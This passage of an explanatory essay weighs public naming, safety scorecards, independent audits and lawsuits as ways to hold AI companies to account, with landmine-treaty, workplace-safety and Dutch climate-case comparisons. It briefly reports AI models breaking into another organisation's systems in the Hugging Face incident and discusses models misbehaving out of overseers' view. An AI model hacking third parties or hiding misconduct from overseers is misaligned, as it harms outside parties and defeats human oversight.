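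Exposing violations has worked best on governments that had joined the Mine Ban Treaty and wanted to look law-abiding. After journalists and campaigners documented that Yemen's Republican Guard had laid mines near the capital in 2011, the Yemeni government admitted a violation in 2013 and promised to investigate. Civil war broke out before anyone was held to account. Ukraine also promised to investigate reports that its forces had used mines around Izium in 2022, and Human Rights Watch found in December 2025 that Ukraine was still investigating.

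Myanmar never joined the Mine Ban Treaty, and public reporting of its mine use has had no visible effect. Its military has used mines every year since the first Landmine Monitor report in 1999, according to Counter-IED Report's *Myanmar*.

Members have done better at clearing mined land. *Landmine casualties hit four-year high as treaty setbacks deepen* (Global Issues, 2025) reports that Oman finished clearance in 2025, the first member to do so since 2020, and that more than half of the affected members reduced their contamination in 2024. But clearance depends on money as well as reputation, and some programmes stalled when the United States froze its funding in 2025.

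### Whether naming changes behaviour

Nobody has isolated the effect of Landmine Monitor, because it covers every country and leaves no unmonitored group for comparison. Researchers have better evidence on other kinds of public naming.

Some of the clearest evidence on publicising violations comes from American workplaces. In 2009 the federal safety regulator, OSHA, began issuing press releases about employers whose fines exceeded a cut-off, usually $40,000. In *Regulation by Shaming* (2020), the economist Matthew Johnson compared cases just above the cut-off with cases just below it, which were about equally serious but got no press release. After a press release, inspectors found 73 per cent fewer violations at other workplaces in the same industry within five kilometres. Johnson estimated that OSHA would have needed 210 extra inspections to match the effect of one press release.

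That is a very large effect, but the press releases came from a regulator that could also inspect and fine the neighbours, which a charity cannot do. Aaron Chatterji and Michael Toffel studied something closer to a charity's scorecard in *How Firms Respond to Being Rated* (2010). When a private agency extended its environmental ratings to companies it had not previously rated, those with poor ratings later improved more than other companies, especially where improvement was cheap. Investors used these ratings, so a bad one could affect a company's access to money.

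Governments have responded less consistently. Emilie Hafner-Burton's *Sticks and Stones* (2008) covers 145 countries from 1975 to 2000. Governments that Amnesty, the UN or the press had criticised often improved political rights afterwards, but killings and torture usually continued and sometimes increased. Such results are hard to interpret because the worst governments attract the most criticism. As the boomerang pattern would predict, Amanda Murdie and David Davis found in 2012 that criticism from human rights groups worked better when the groups were also active inside the country and other governments or organisations joined in.

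Public naming therefore seems most likely to change behaviour when the change is easy and carries little commercial risk. An AI company can publish a missing safety document in a week, but it risks losing customers if it stops training models while its rivals continue.

### Grades for AI companies

The best-known scorecard in AI is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). The July edition rates nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, including risk assessment, current harms and governance. The institute's staff collected public documents and test results up to 3 June and sent the companies a survey. Seven experts then gave each company a grade in each area, which the institute averaged.

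| Company | December 2025 | July 2026 | Existential safety, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | D+ |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | D |
| Meta | D | D+ | F |
| Z.ai | D | D− | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | D− | F |
| xAI | D | F | F |
| DeepSeek | D | F | F |
| Mistral | Not graded | F | F |

The reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped promises to pause unilaterally if their models approached a dangerous threshold. Some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) describes the voluntary system as eroding before governments have built a lasting replacement.

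The index has been published since 2024, so public grading did not prevent this retreat. No company seems to have said publicly that it changed a policy because of its grade. Google DeepMind objected in July 2025 that the index did not account for all of the company's safety work. Meta's grade rose after it published a more detailed safety framework, but Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI also published or updated theirs as legal deadlines approached in Europe and the United States. The deadlines explain the new and updated frameworks at least as well as the grades do.

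The index is also easier to dispute than a count of mines. Each reviewer decides how to weight the evidence, and the institute keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders cannot recalculate a score. The institute also campaigns for restrictions on the companies it grades, and one reviewer leads Encode, a youth campaign for AI regulation. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) points out that a score does not certify how safely a company's models behave in use. A hospital choosing between two models could use the index to compare the developers' policies, but not to find out which model makes fewer dangerous mistakes.

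Watchdogs can make more definite accusations when they check a single promise. In February 2026 the Midas Project, an American watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing a coding model without safeguards that its own safety framework required. OpenAI had rated the model a high cybersecurity risk. The company replied that the framework required those safeguards only if a model could also work autonomously for long periods, but conceded that the wording was ambiguous. California's frontier AI law requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish, so disputes like this can now lead to penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

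### What outsiders can and cannot see

The Midas Project could make its accusation because the framework, the model and OpenAI's risk rating were public. Outsiders can read policies, test released models and study known incidents. They can't see training runs, models that companies use only internally, or unpublished test results. Satellite images show how big a data centre is and how much cooling equipment it has, but not what the chips inside are doing.

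Outsiders learned of the Hugging Face incident largely because OpenAI's models broke into another organisation's systems. Hetzscholdt (2026) notes in *Four nonprofits are suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, and SpaceX* that Hugging Face could publish its own findings, and that two independent research groups, METR and Redwood Research, investigated parts of the incident. If the models had misbehaved only on OpenAI's computers, the public might never have found out.

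To catch such a case, independent evaluators would need to test models during training, before internal use and before release. They would need a version without the usual refusals, because a model that declines to write an attack may still be able to write one. They would also need the model's reasoning records, the company's incident logs and time to question staff. They would need the right to publish their conclusions without the company's approval, though the company could reasonably ask them to leave out details that would help an attacker.

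Who pays auditors also matters. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution. In a two-year experiment described in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors* (2013), Esther Duflo and colleagues assigned some auditors to factories at random, paid them from a central fund, and checked some of their readings. These auditors were about 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories they inspected polluted less.

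AI companies still mostly choose who examines them. The White House accord of 29 September asks signatories, including OpenAI and Anthropic, to commission outside safety checks and to track risks during training and deployment. It sets no compulsory timetable or penalty, according to EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026). The letters on independent evaluation asked for more. The EU's AI Office can demand access by law, but campaigners have no such right.

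### The San Francisco lawsuit

A lawsuit can give campaigners some of the access they lack, because a court can order a company to hand over documents. It can also directly cost the company money. On 12 November 2026, four nonprofits (Public Citizen, the Irreplaceable Education Fund, the Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI) sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco Superior Court.

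EconoTimes reports that they want two court orders. The first would bar the companies from developing or deploying any system more capable than the best one they had on the day of the filing. The second would bar them from letting AI systems autonomously conduct or direct research into more capable systems. For these five developers, the first order would have much the same effect as the moratorium that campaigners called for in September.

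The suit relies on California's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful and unfair business practices. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists five practices that the plaintiffs call unlawful:

- letting AI improve itself recursively
- trying to build AI that is broadly as intelligent as people, or more so
- putting powerful models into use when they could cause a catastrophe
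- putting models into use that break into other people's computers
- putting models into use that their makers could lose control of.

The plaintiffs also call the companies' conduct a public nuisance, meaning that it harms public health or interferes with people's use of their property.

Private plaintiffs can sue under this law only if they have lost money or property themselves. These nonprofits say they had to divert resources from other planned work to deal with the threats from the companies' models (Swenson 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*). California's Supreme Court accepted a similar argument in 2023 from a doctors' association that had sued the insurer Aetna, so the nonprofits may well meet this requirement.

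The breadth of the order is a bigger problem. The same court held in 1999 that judges cannot use the Unfair Competition Law to forbid conduct that the legislature has permitted. The companies can argue that California has already chosen to regulate frontier AI with a law that requires disclosure and lets development continue. The plaintiffs can reply that no disclosure law permits anyone to hack third parties. That reply is strong for the fourth practice on their list but much weaker for the second, because no existing law forbids building a very capable model.

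Hetzscholdt finds the evidence of safety failures substantial but thinks the case for this particular injunction is much harder to make. He objects that the complaint treats incomplete understanding of a model as an inability to control it, although governments allow aircraft and medicines whose behavior nobody can fully predict. A judge would also have to decide whether a new model is "more capable" if it is better at programming but worse at chemistry.

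The plaintiffs quote the companies' own leaders at length, including Amodei's estimate of a 25 per cent chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly". These quotations make it hard for the companies to call the danger imaginary. But if courts treat public warnings as admissions, company lawyers will tell executives to stop giving them, and campaigners will lose some of their most persuasive evidence.

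On 13 November, Bot Mutiny found no ruling and no response from any defendant. With appeals, a decision on an order this broad could take years. The plaintiffs could benefit sooner if the judge lets the case proceed and they obtain internal test results, much as lawsuits by American states uncovered the tobacco industry's documents.

State governments are also suing, and they have more money and legal authority than a charity. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) reports that Florida sued OpenAI in June and asked a judge in September to bar the company from developing new models without outside oversight. That request was still pending in mid-November. Eight other states sued OpenAI in October. They want financial penalties, and a ban on self-improving models unless the company can ensure they are aligned with human values.

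After Florida's request, OpenAI said it had paused training its most capable models until it had more safeguards. Altman has attributed the pause to the Hugging Face incident, so the lawsuit probably had little influence on it. Companies also face legal risk if they slow down together. Bot Mutiny mentions a separate suit that accuses Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI division of illegally agreeing to slow AI development.

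### The Dutch climate case

Campaigners have won a sweeping court order before. In 2013 the Dutch environmental group Urgenda and almost 900 citizens sued the Netherlands for doing too little about climate change. In 2015 a court in The Hague ordered the government to cut greenhouse gas emissions to at least 25 per cent below their 1990 level by the end of 2020. Existing plans would have cut them by 17 per cent at most. The government lost both its appeals, the second in December 2019, when the Supreme Court upheld the order under the European Convention on Human Rights.

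The judges drew the number from the UN climate science panel's range of 25 to 40 per cent cuts for rich countries, which the Dutch government had accepted in international talks. The courts also let the government choose how to cut emissions, which helped to answer the objection that judges were making policy.

The government closed a coal power station in Amsterdam at the end of 2019, five years earlier than planned, and limited output at others. Emissions in 2020 were just over 25 per cent below the 1990 level. But the pandemic and a mild winter had reduced energy use, and emissions rose again in 2021. The order clearly made the government act sooner, but without the pandemic the country would probably have missed the target.

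A later case is closer to the one in San Francisco because the defendant was a company. In 2021 another Dutch court ordered Shell to cut its emissions by 45 per cent by 2030, including emissions from the fuel its customers burn. An appeal court overturned the order in November 2024. It agreed that Shell had a duty to limit its emissions, but found no scientific consensus on the percentage by which an individual company should cut them.

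The American plaintiffs face the same difficulty, but it is worse for them. Climate scientists agree on how to measure emissions, whereas AI researchers have no agreed unit of capability and no accepted limit to put in a court order. The plaintiffs have avoided choosing a limit by using the companies' best models on the filing date, but the date they sued doesn't show when AI becomes too dangerous.

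A court could more easily enforce a standard that a company wrote for itself. For example, it could order a developer to run the tests promised in its framework before releasing its next model. Under California's frontier AI law, only the attorney general can sue a developer for breaking its own framework, so campaigners would have to find a breach and persuade the attorney general to act.
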